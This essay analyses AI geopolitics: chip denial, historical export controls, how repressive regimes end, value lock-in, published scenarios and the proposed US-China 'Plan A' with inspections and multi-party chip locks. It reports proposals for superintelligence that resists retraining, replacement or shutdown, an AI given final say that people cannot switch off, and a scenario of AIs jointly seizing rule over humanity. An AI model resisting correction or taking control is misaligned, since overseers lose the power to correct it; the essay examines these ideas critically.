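The research organisation Forethought suggests that middle powers use the leverage they already have. The United States needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. In return, its allies should demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would threaten to supply China instead.

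The article concedes that this threat is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. It would also be hard to believe, because Taiwan can hardly offer its best chips to the government that claims the island, and European states depend on American military protection. China would have to promise access to its own best models, and could later withdraw it just as the United States could. Chatham House adds that a country can lose its leverage through the ordinary sale of a company, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

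Even a signed deal might not last, because the United States could need its allies less once it had superintelligence. Forethought therefore suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. These would bring back the dangers of states threatening each other's data centres, but between allies.

The last safeguard it suggests for protecting allies from American domination is to design superintelligence so that it refuses to help the United States overpower other countries. To be binding, the refusal would have to survive every American attempt to retrain, replace or shut down the system. The author acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing military and political power from humans to AI, which Americans might consider insane.

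### What earlier controls showed

COCOM is the closest precedent for one bloc denying technology to another. It had no treaty, and its members, which included Japan and most of NATO, had to agree unanimously on what to restrict. Members' support for the restrictions was often weak. In the 1950s they applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and others followed. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly helped supply the Soviet Union with machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

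COCOM's export controls nevertheless coincided with a lasting technological gap. From the early 1970s the Soviet bloc built copies of IBM's computers, and it stayed years behind. Central planning explains part of the gap, so we can't attribute all of it to the controls. Poor computers did not make the bloc less repressive either. East Germany's secret police watched millions of people with informers and paper files.

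The American controls on encryption in the 1990s failed much faster. The US government let companies export software only with weak encryption, which for years usually meant 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Companies in countries with looser rules could sell stronger products, so American firms lost business, and anyone who really wanted strong encryption could still get it. Foreigners who used the weaker American software, including dissidents, were easier to spy on.

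AI chips, like the machines that COCOM restricted, are physical goods, and a rival can't download the factory needed to make them. Chip controls can therefore work for years, but controls on a model will probably fail once its weights are public, as controls on encryption did. The June order worked at once because Anthropic had kept the models' weights private and could stop running the models.

Allies that haven't agreed to depend on another country's technology may build their own, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European countries trusted Washington with their defence, yet they paid for their own system, Galileo. *Sovereign by necessity?* predicts that fear of losing frontier AI will cause similar duplication. This would be much harder than duplicating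 GPS, because Europe could build and launch its own satellites but can't yet make advanced AI chips without factories in Taiwan and technology from the United States.

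## Could such a dystopia last?

East Germany spied on its people even with poor computers, but communist rule there collapsed within a few months in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. Most repressive regimes have ended for at least one of five reasons: a leader died and the successors quarrelled or changed course, soldiers and police stopped obeying, the economy failed, people saw that their neighbours lived more freely, or a foreign army won. How long a repressive world of AI blocs could last depends on how many of these threats AI or the blocs would remove.

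### What has ended repressive regimes

The death of a ruler is often a turning point. In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. But North Korea's Kim family has handed down power twice without help from AI. AI could help an heir uncover plots, and a system trained to carry out a dead ruler's wishes could obstruct reformers. Rivals would also have something new to fight over, since whoever controlled the system might control the state.

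Several governments fell in 1989 because their enforcers did not defend them. In Leipzig that October, about 70,000 people marched and the security forces did not shoot. In Romania the army changed sides in December, and the regime fell within days. AI threatens this safeguard most directly, because machines could replace the enforcers. A few technicians would still have to keep the machines running, and the regime would depend on each of them more than regimes now depend on an ordinary policeman.

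A financial crisis helped end Suharto's 32-year rule of Indonesia in 1998, but economic failure doesn't always bring down a repressive government. North Korea's government survived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. AI could make a repressive country's economy richer and less dependent on its workers. Compute denial works against this by leaving the denied side's industry with less AI.

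More than two and a half million East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, the exodus resumed and helped bring down the East German government. AI makes it easier for a state to censor foreign news and to spot people who plan to leave, though it also translates that news for anyone who can get it.

Defeat in war ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia. Nuclear weapons have already made such a defeat unlikely for a great power, so AI can do little to reduce the chance further. AI could even make defeat more likely again if it gave one side a decisive military advantage.

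Removing some of these dangers would lengthen a regime's life without making it permanent. The table uses invented rates and assumes that each danger has a 1 percent chance per year of ending the regime, independently of the others. The last row shows what happens if only one danger remains and its yearly chance falls to 0.1 percent.

| Dangers that remain | Average life of the regime | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
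|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 20 years | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| Three | 34 years | 5% | practically 0% |
| One | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| One, at 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |

A regime would have to keep its total risk of collapse below about 0.07 percent a year to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. The dangers it faces are linked, because an economic crisis often ends a regime by leading the police to stop obeying. Machines that always obeyed would therefore make economic crises less dangerous too.

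### Orwell's super-states and Caplan's world government

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Muskets and rifles had helped revolutionaries and small nations, but tanks and bombers favoured large industrial states, and only three or four countries could hope to build the atomic bomb.

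Orwell expected two or three super-states to have the bomb and to agree tacitly never to use it on each other, threatening only people who couldn't retaliate. A small self-appointed group would rule each super-state and cut its population off from the outside world. Since the super-states couldn't conquer each other and their populations couldn't revolt, the arrangement might be "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

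Frontier AI fits the first half of Orwell's rule, because very few companies and states can afford to build it. In one respect it fits better than the bomb did, since a government can use AI, but not a nuclear weapon, to find dissidents in its own capital. But the bomb stayed expensive, whereas any given AI ability gets cheaper every year, so dissidents may soon own what only a state can afford today. Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and a government with the newest models might well be able to counter older ones.

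As Orwell forecast, the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly during the Cold War. Contrary to his forecast, the United States, Britain and France built the bomb and remained democracies, and dozens of colonies became independent. Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) points to a possibility he overlooked, that a super-state might collapse. The Soviet Union collapsed with its nuclear arsenal intact. The arsenal protected it from conquest, but not from economic decline or from its own people and officials.

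Caplan thinks a single world state is the greater danger. "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) argues that outside competitors undermine totalitarian rule, so a world government would be harder to escape than several rival ones. On Econlib (2008), he quotes his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. He also warns that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about something worse.

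His 5 percent is one economist's judgment from before modern AI, and it is not an estimate of how likely repression is to last under rival blocs. His argument also depends on what the competitors are like. Orwell's super-states are all oligarchies, so their subjects have nowhere better to go, and the states have almost no contact with one another, so subjects wouldn't know if a better place existed.

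Historically, rivals seem to undermine repression when they are visibly freer and within reach, as West Germany was for East Germans. South Korea is freer than the North, but the North blocks contact so thoroughly that only about 30,000 people have escaped to the South, and the regime is still in power. China and the Soviet Union were enemies in the 1960s, but neither offered a freer life, and Mao used the Soviet threat to prepare his population for war. Three repressive blocs could each use the threat of the other two in the same way.

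Today's blocs differ greatly from Orwell's. Many democracies belong to the American bloc, memberships overlap, and people still travel and trade between blocs. Denying chips to a country doesn't in itself stop its citizens from learning how others live. The danger would grow if each bloc also banned the other's models, because people would then ask about life abroad using AI that their own side controlled. Orwell noticed something similar about radio. People had expected it to bring nations together, but governments used it to keep them apart.

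Competition has also limited repression because a state that silences its scientists and engineers tends to fall behind. If AI did most of the research, a ruler could be more repressive without weakening the country as much. Caplan's argument would then rest mainly on people's ability to compare their country with others and escape to them.

### Goals that outlive the ruler

Regimes also change without being overthrown, as new officials reinterpret what the founder wanted. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could stop this drift by making it technically feasible to perfectly preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values. The paper claims that institutions built on AGI could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

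Storing the values is the easier part. Suppose a government keeps five digital copies, each with a 1 percent chance of damage in any year, and once a year restores all of them to the version that most copies share. Three or more copies would fail in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, a majority would fail about once in two billion years. But these figures assume that the copies fail independently, and extra copies offer no protection against a hacker or a new ruler who alters them all at once.

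A system that enforced the values would have to apply them to situations the founder never imagined, and defend itself against people who wanted to change them. That requires several things:

- AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee
- machines that can do the work of officials, soldiers and engineers, so that the regime doesn't depend on people who might change their minds
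- no one inside the regime who can retrain the system or switch it off
- no outside power strong enough to destroy it

The first of these means that a dictator needs the same solution to the problem of controlling AI as everyone else. Without it, the AI's goals might last instead of the dictator's.

*What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, quotes Riedel, who counts values as locked in when a single decision-making agency stands at the top of the world order and its values don't change. A world of rival blocs has no such agency. Each bloc might still preserve its own regime for a long time if neither could harm the other, as Orwell imagined, but it would have to keep up with a rival that was also improving its AI. Two blocs could also create a single top agency by giving a shared AI system the power to enforce a settlement between them.

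Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubted the evidence for it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He could cite only informal notes by Riedel. The later paper, whose main document is 40 pages long, answers part of that complaint, but it argues that lock-in is feasible, a much weaker claim than that it is likely.

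### Rival blocs in published scenarios

Two groups have written detailed stories about AI and world politics. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, based on published research and 26 interviews. These stories differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI, and in the outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, its adversaries or neither, or development stops. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five, each with two endings, in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. The table compares the stories most shaped by competition between the United States and China.

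| Story | How it ends | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAND: Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The American-led alliance widens its lead | Allies deny chips together, and developers keep AI under control |
| RAND: Cold War 2 | Both powers have similar AGI, with a constant risk of war | Each side's attempt at denial fails |
| CFG: Arms Race, "Hot War" | The powers bomb each other's data centres and approach nuclear war | China invades Taiwan, and automated forces retaliate within seconds |
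| CFG: Arms Race, "Multipolar World" | Three blocs keep an uneasy truce | China blockades Taiwan instead, and a nuclear threat wins American concessions |
| CFG: Diplomacy, "Licensed Utopia" | A treaty licenses advanced AI | Researchers learn to detect when AI deceives them |
| CFG: Diplomacy, "Unstable Pause" | Both powers start to loosen their limits | Researchers can't make AI safe, and neither side trusts the other |

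Rivalry plays a smaller part in CFG's other three scenarios. In Plateau, AI progress stalls and officials stop expecting a decisive military advantage. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate while chip controls hold China back. In Take-off, American and Chinese companies race to superintelligence, and the result depends on whether AI systems really share their makers' goals.

The two RAND stories in the table differ on whether denial works. The coalition succeeds because allies cooperate with the United States, which doesn't control the chip supply chain alone. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether technical leadership would bring a lasting advantage, since a country close behind might get most of the benefits.

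"Multipolar World" comes closest of these stories to describing a stable system of blocs. The United States pauses some military AI programmes and promises no further restrictions on AI hardware, while China pauses some of its own programmes and guarantees supplies of critical minerals. Outside auditors watch data centres and chip factories. The European Union becomes the third power after arguing that it can't monitor AI it doesn't understand. But the story ends little more than a year into the truce, whose survival depends on replacing existing chips with ones that record and restrict training.

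Only one of CFG's ten endings describes a regime that lasts for generations. In "Loss of Control", the second ending of Take-off, AI systems with conflicting goals negotiate instead of fighting because a fight could destroy them all. They build a single successor to pursue a compromise among their aims, and by 2196 it rules the remaining 220 million people under total surveillance. A settlement enforced by a shared AI might also produce a single ruler without any rival winning.

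These stories don't show how likely such futures are. RAND chose its stories for their impact and says they are not predictions, and the Centre for Future Generations calls its own "not predictive". Having six stories about rivalry instead of one doesn't make rivalry more likely. Expert assumptions can also date quickly. RAND's *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. It also said that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear technology. By 2025, RAND was treating export controls on chips as a possible way to determine how many countries and companies could build advanced AI.

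### A resting state or a passage

Orwell thought only slow changes in population could upset the balance between his super-states. A balance based on AI could shift much faster. Suppose the leading bloc's research adds six months to its lead every year, while the other bloc closes half of the existing gap every year by copying. The lead settles at 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months. If better security and compute denial limit the other bloc to closing a fifth of the gap each year, the lead settles at 30 months.

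The lead may also reinforce itself, as Egan expects. If it grows by a further tenth of its size each year, it settles at 6 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1) = 60 months. If self-reinforcement outpaces copying, the lead keeps growing. The blocs would then give way to one side's dominance, and compute denial would make that more likely by slowing the follower.

War could end the balance even if neither side pulled ahead. If the chance of war were 1 percent each year, another invented figure, the chance over fifty years would be about 40 percent. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for four decades, which shows that rivals can do so, but one case is weak evidence of how likely they are to succeed.

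Agreement between rivals is the remaining way out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that doesn't follow human aims, could create conditions for cooperation.

A world of rival blocs therefore looks transitional, although the transition could take decades. Repression inside a bloc could outlast the rivalry, especially if machines enforced it. It would be hardest to reverse if one bloc won outright, or if the blocs agreed to put all advanced AI under a single authority that nobody could remove. Caplan warns about the second possibility, which makes the design of any agreement as important as the decision to seek one.

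## Could rivals limit dangerous AI together with less danger to freedom?

An agreement between the United States and China would limit AI in both countries, whereas compute denial does not limit American AI. Each country would inspect the other's data centres, and other countries would get chips, models or money for joining. But an agreement could also unite the two strongest governments in one system for controlling computers, which is close to what Caplan fears.

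Experts are divided on whether a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 43 percent of respondents expected that it would, while 53 percent expected the same of a conflict between the United States and China. The Council suggests that respondents may have had Cold War arms control in mind, which kept the number of nuclear powers small. An agreement could also be written to spread AI more widely, and the most detailed proposal so far tries to do that.

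### Plan A, year by year

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. The plan is a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary for business readers (Hamamoto, 2026), the deal begins in 2029 with a count of the world's AI chips. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s declare them first. Within a year, the governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s. They can't trace about 1 percent of sales to a final location. Satellite images reveal half of these missing chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

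Those figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100s, so 1 percent is 2.8 million. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, puts the untracked share at 1.5 percent, or 4.2 million, in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). A cheat would struggle to gather all these chips in one place, and the authors assume that a secret project would have about 500,000.

During the count, the governments pause all new training. Companies may keep running existing models, and each side fits devices to the other's data centres to confirm that they are used for nothing else. Chips then move to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. Auditors at the factories check that new chips go there too.

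Training resumes in 2030 under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still build the models. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the ceiling and spend several years using these systems for alignment research. In case the systems are untrustworthy, guards search people who enter or leave the data centres, network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI from other companies and countries monitors each system.

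Companies must also publish their research. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, this covers model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but not what customers do with the models. Outsiders could then look for dangerous practices or hidden loyalties trained into a model. Published methods would also help others catch up, and in the story dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier.

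If the deal collapses, either power can halt the other's newest chips, perhaps by using a remote switch or because the chips are within its reach. In the story, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. The authors call this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". They want progress to come mainly from larger training runs because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

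The story ends around 2040 with governments giving AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, once researchers are very confident that it is aligned. This step could matter more for freedom than any of the inspections. People still decide ordinary policy, but an AI could stop a leader who attempted a coup. Hamamoto reports that people eventually could not shut these systems down. Such a system would be very hard for a dictator to overcome, and also for citizens who later decided that its designers had made a mistake. Alexander says governments should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure about superintelligence, but the handover of nuclear weapons comes before that.

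### Does denial end, or move to the outsiders?

Under Plan A, the United States would stop denying chips to China, but the two countries wouldn't have equal compute. The United States would get 35 percent of the world's AI compute, China 20 percent, and all other countries 45 percent. Per person, the American share would be about seven times China's and about fifteen times that of the rest of the world. The rest of the world's share would go mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories.

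The plan divides money even more unequally. In 2032, it uses fees for compute and robots to pay a dividend of $45,000 to each American adult and an average of $1,200 to people abroad. By 2035, the figures are about $1 million and $9,000. Hamamoto reports that the authors consider this a concession to politics, not a fair division.

Other countries can join as observers with little real voting power. In return for accepting the rules, they receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. A country that refused inspections would presumably get no new chips, because the factories could supply only licensed customers. The two leading powers would therefore stop denying each other chips and would jointly set the terms on which everyone else could get them.

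The agreement that MIRI researchers drafted in November 2025 would stop most AI progress instead of pacing it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above set amounts of computation and research that advances dangerous capabilities. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would hold only if no outsider trained a more powerful model, so the coalition would have to persuade every capable state to join or keep chips from those that refused.

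Haydn Belfield proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would keep AI chips from states that do not join. If China joined, only the remaining outsiders would be denied chips, but if it refused, the treaty would be compute denial with more countries enforcing it. The nuclear treaty is a mixed precedent. Most countries joined and kept their promises, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons.

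| Agreement | What members may do | What happens to denial |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Train AI up to a shared, rising ceiling | Ends between the leaders; continues for states that refuse inspection |
| MIRI draft | Use existing AI, but not train beyond fixed limits | Binds members equally; probably needed against capable outsiders |
| Belfield's treaty | Obtain AI chips | Falls on every state outside |

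The choice between a rising ceiling and a halt depends partly on how long rivals can cooperate. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* would prefer a shutdown if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help safety research, but it doubts the deal would be stable. In a discussion in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, someone who appears to be a Plan A author puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50 percent. Spread evenly over eleven years, that is a risk of about 6 percent a year. With the same yearly risk, a 25-year halt would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting. However, a simpler agreement might last longer, and the yearly risk might fall as the two sides got used to it.

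A halt would give governments fewer new tools for surveillance, but as training got cheaper, inspectors would have to watch owners of ever smaller amounts of computing power. The ban on research might slow the fall in training costs, but it would restrict scientists' freedom to publish. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. One author replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly run it.

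### Who settles a dispute?

Plan A describes in detail how each power could see and destroy the other's compute, but it contains almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to destruction. In the story, nations decide whether a training method is too dangerous by a majority "weighted by bargaining clout". One critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed on a procedure for disputes so that the outcome would not depend only on who was stronger. Without a similar procedure, governments may refuse to make their economies so vulnerable to a rival.

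One author replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that even without one, open research and rivals' ability to halt each other's chips would be better than the present situation. The critic thinks the gap is hard to fill because Washington would reject any tie-breaking vote that Beijing could accept, and vice versa.

*Total research transparency would be nice* treats open research as the main way the regime would arrive at its rules. But seeing a danger early doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. A reader of the launch post imagined an Indian company that publishes a training method but leaves out some details, and whose model seems subtly smarter. American regulators hear about it amid complaints about biased European models and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time they make progress with their Indian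 counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and no government thinks the matter is worth a crisis. The reader guessed that this kind of regulation could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress, and had more faith in controlling chips and chip factories.

Smaller penalties, such as halting one data centre for a month, would help because governments wouldn't have to choose between complaining and destroying a rival's newest computers. Governments would still need to agree on who could impose the penalties.

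### Keeping the controls and dropping the freedoms

Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models because users could remove their safeguards. The ban would hurt even people who never run a model themselves. Small companies use open-weight models to offer private AI on their own servers, which gives customers who distrust the large developers an alternative. Defenders of open-weight models compare them to strong encryption, which protects dissidents better when many ordinary people use it too, because using it then doesn't single anyone out.

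Supporters of the plan answer that few people run their own models today and that governments will probably ban the most capable models anyway. One author has said the plan would still work without that ban. He expected that without it terrorists would eventually engineer a pandemic, but thought defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst.

The deeper objection is that governments could adopt the ban and the chip controls but leave out everything that spreads power. A critic argued that for any plan that limits the people who carry it out, there is a similar plan without those limits, and those people will prefer it. The author replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much better than one world dictator.

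His reply compares the outcomes fairly, but it doesn't explain what would keep the protections in place. Washington and Beijing could most easily drop the parts of the deal that protect freedom. They need the chip count, the inspections and the power to halt each other's chips, because neither could trust the deal without them. They don't need each other's citizens to have private conversations with AI, or companies in Brazil or India to catch up. They do need to see each other's research, but they could exchange it confidentially instead of making it public.

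Third countries might supply some of the missing pressure. A supporter of the plan suggested that European governments would want to use a European AI for state secrets and would insist on proof that the other governments couldn't read them. Companies could sell the same protection to the public. The critic doubted that governments would extend this protection to foreigners.

### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

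Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A wins China over with concessions that Washington would refuse. China would get American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Inspections can show that both sides are keeping an agreement, but they don't resolve the dispute over who should be ahead.

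Mowshowitz reports a similar view from other commentators, that China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that locks in American superiority. China might therefore reject Plan A's division of compute, which gives 35 percent to the United States and 20 percent to China, even though both would face the same ceiling on capability. Mowshowitz agrees that terms acceptable to both will be hard to find, but notes that deals have often looked impossible until a crisis made them urgent. He doesn't endorse the plan as written.

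China might also see no need for a deal. One critic, who puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, says China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The critic adds that China may not see falling slightly behind in AI as defeat. One of the authors replied that the side falling behind usually wants a deal more, so if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign.

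A wider American lead makes Beijing more interested in limits and Washington less interested. Agreement seems most likely when each side thinks it could lose, but compute denial is meant to give the United States too large a lead to fear losing.

The authors put the chance that governments carry out Plan A at 3 to 15 percent. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now favours a different order, in which the United States would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Because much Chinese progress builds on American work, he expects slower American development to slow China as well. The United States could start without China's agreement, but it would have to accept some risk that China didn't follow.

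### Data centres as hostages

If each side placed its newest computers where the other could attack them, neither should gain by cheating, and the immediate target of an attack would be machines rather than people. But the arrangement could also tempt a government to strike first. Nuclear deterrence relies partly on radar that detects missiles in flight. No instrument would detect the start of a rival's dangerous leap in AI, and experts might disagree about whether one was under way.

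Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 3, and losing one's own computers is worth 0. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of avoiding retaliation is above one in three. If a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will attack first, the agreement is worth only 0.5 to it, and the threshold falls to one in six. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fear of being attacked can give a government a reason to attack first. The losses might also be unequal, so a country whose economy relied less on AI could gain an advantage over its rivals by destroying everyone's compute, including its own.

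Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a related danger. Under Plan A, countries amass huge amounts of compute while the rules forbid some of the most effective ways to use it. A government that broke the rules could apply all the banned techniques at once and might have superintelligence within a week. Other governments would know this and might be tempted to act first.

The growth in compute makes secret projects less of a threat. In the story, the world has 60 billion H100s' worth of chips by 2034, more than 200 times the total in 2029. If the hidden 1 percent didn't grow, it would shrink to less than 0.005 percent of the total. But the growth also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because the legal data centres could then be used to race. The authors rely mainly on the hostage arrangement's mutual threat of destruction to prevent a sudden race, and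 they would lose that protection if the arrangement failed.

An alternative is to restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve more freely. One author listed this among about five plans that might compete with Plan A. A reader suggested dismantling chip factories and chipmaking machines, because they thought rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. The author thought this might be as good as Plan A, but warned that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more if few others existed.

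### Locks with several keys

A multi-party lock could make the power to halt chips less dangerous. Each chip, or a device attached to it, would run only while it held a current permit. Several parties would hold secret keys, and enough of them would have to sign each permit. Permits would expire after a few weeks, so the parties could stop the chips by not renewing them, without bombing a data centre or sending it a command to stop.

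How well the lock works depends heavily on how many signatures it requires. The table uses invented figures. It assumes that each key holder independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a forbidden job and a 10 percent chance of blocking a legitimate one.

| Signatures needed | Chance of permitting a forbidden job | Chance of blocking a legitimate job |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 1% | 19% |
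| At least 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If Washington and Beijing held the only two keys, either could halt the chips, including over an unrelated dispute about trade or Taiwan. Requiring a majority of five keyholders would reduce this danger, provided that the five were really independent. Five governments from one alliance would act more like a single keyholder. Washington and Beijing might also each reject a lock that others could open without its consent.

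The hardware isn't ready. Ansari rates tamper-resistant chips as still needing research. A lock would have to withstand a government that owned the chip and had years to break into it. Chips already in use would need external devices.

Monitoring is closer to being ready. Alexander expects the equipment for Plan A to take one or two years. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists problems that engineers still have to solve, such as keeping the light in a fibre-optic cable strong enough after a splitter diverts part of it to an inspector, and making enough of the equipment in time. He recommends starting with a demonstration that a data centre is only running models, not training them. Data left in memory is another difficulty because it could help a cheat hide work. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo Design apparently took about a day to wipe one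 rack of servers verifiably and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

Until chip locks work, a data centre's location can serve as a crude substitute. Canada could cut the power to a Chinese data centre on its soil without any special chip, which helps explain Plan A's odd choice of locations. But the host country then also has the power to shut down the data centre, and may come under pressure from both sides.

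### Which safeguard answers which danger

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | One power cheats or takes over the system | The powers agree to use it against their own citizens |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Legislators renew them out of habit |
| Publication | Secret projects and hidden loyalties in AI | Better algorithms spread to people who misuse them |
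| No retention of user data | A later government searches old conversations | Someone monitors conversations as they happen |

Shared control does more to protect rivals from each other than to protect the public from them. It would help citizens only if bodies that gain nothing from repression, such as courts or smaller democracies, held some of the keys and the great powers could not overrule them.

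Expiry dates are better suited to governments' domestic powers than to the limits on AI. If a law allowing inspectors to read data-centre records ends after two years, the government has to defend it again. But a limit on AI capability that ends on a known date gives each side reason to prepare for a race as that date approaches.

A rule against keeping user data has one advantage over most privacy laws. A new government can repeal the rule, but it can't recover conversations that companies never stored. It could still record everything from then on. Under Plan A, the strongest version of the rule would cover only a tiny share of the world's AI use, so most people would depend on weaker promises.

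Disclosure rules would have to cover the regulators as well as the companies. The American telephone-records programme relied on a law with an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times before the public learned of the programme. A regime for AI could publish how many data centres its inspectors entered, what kinds of data they read and which governments refused a permit, without revealing any customer's conversations.
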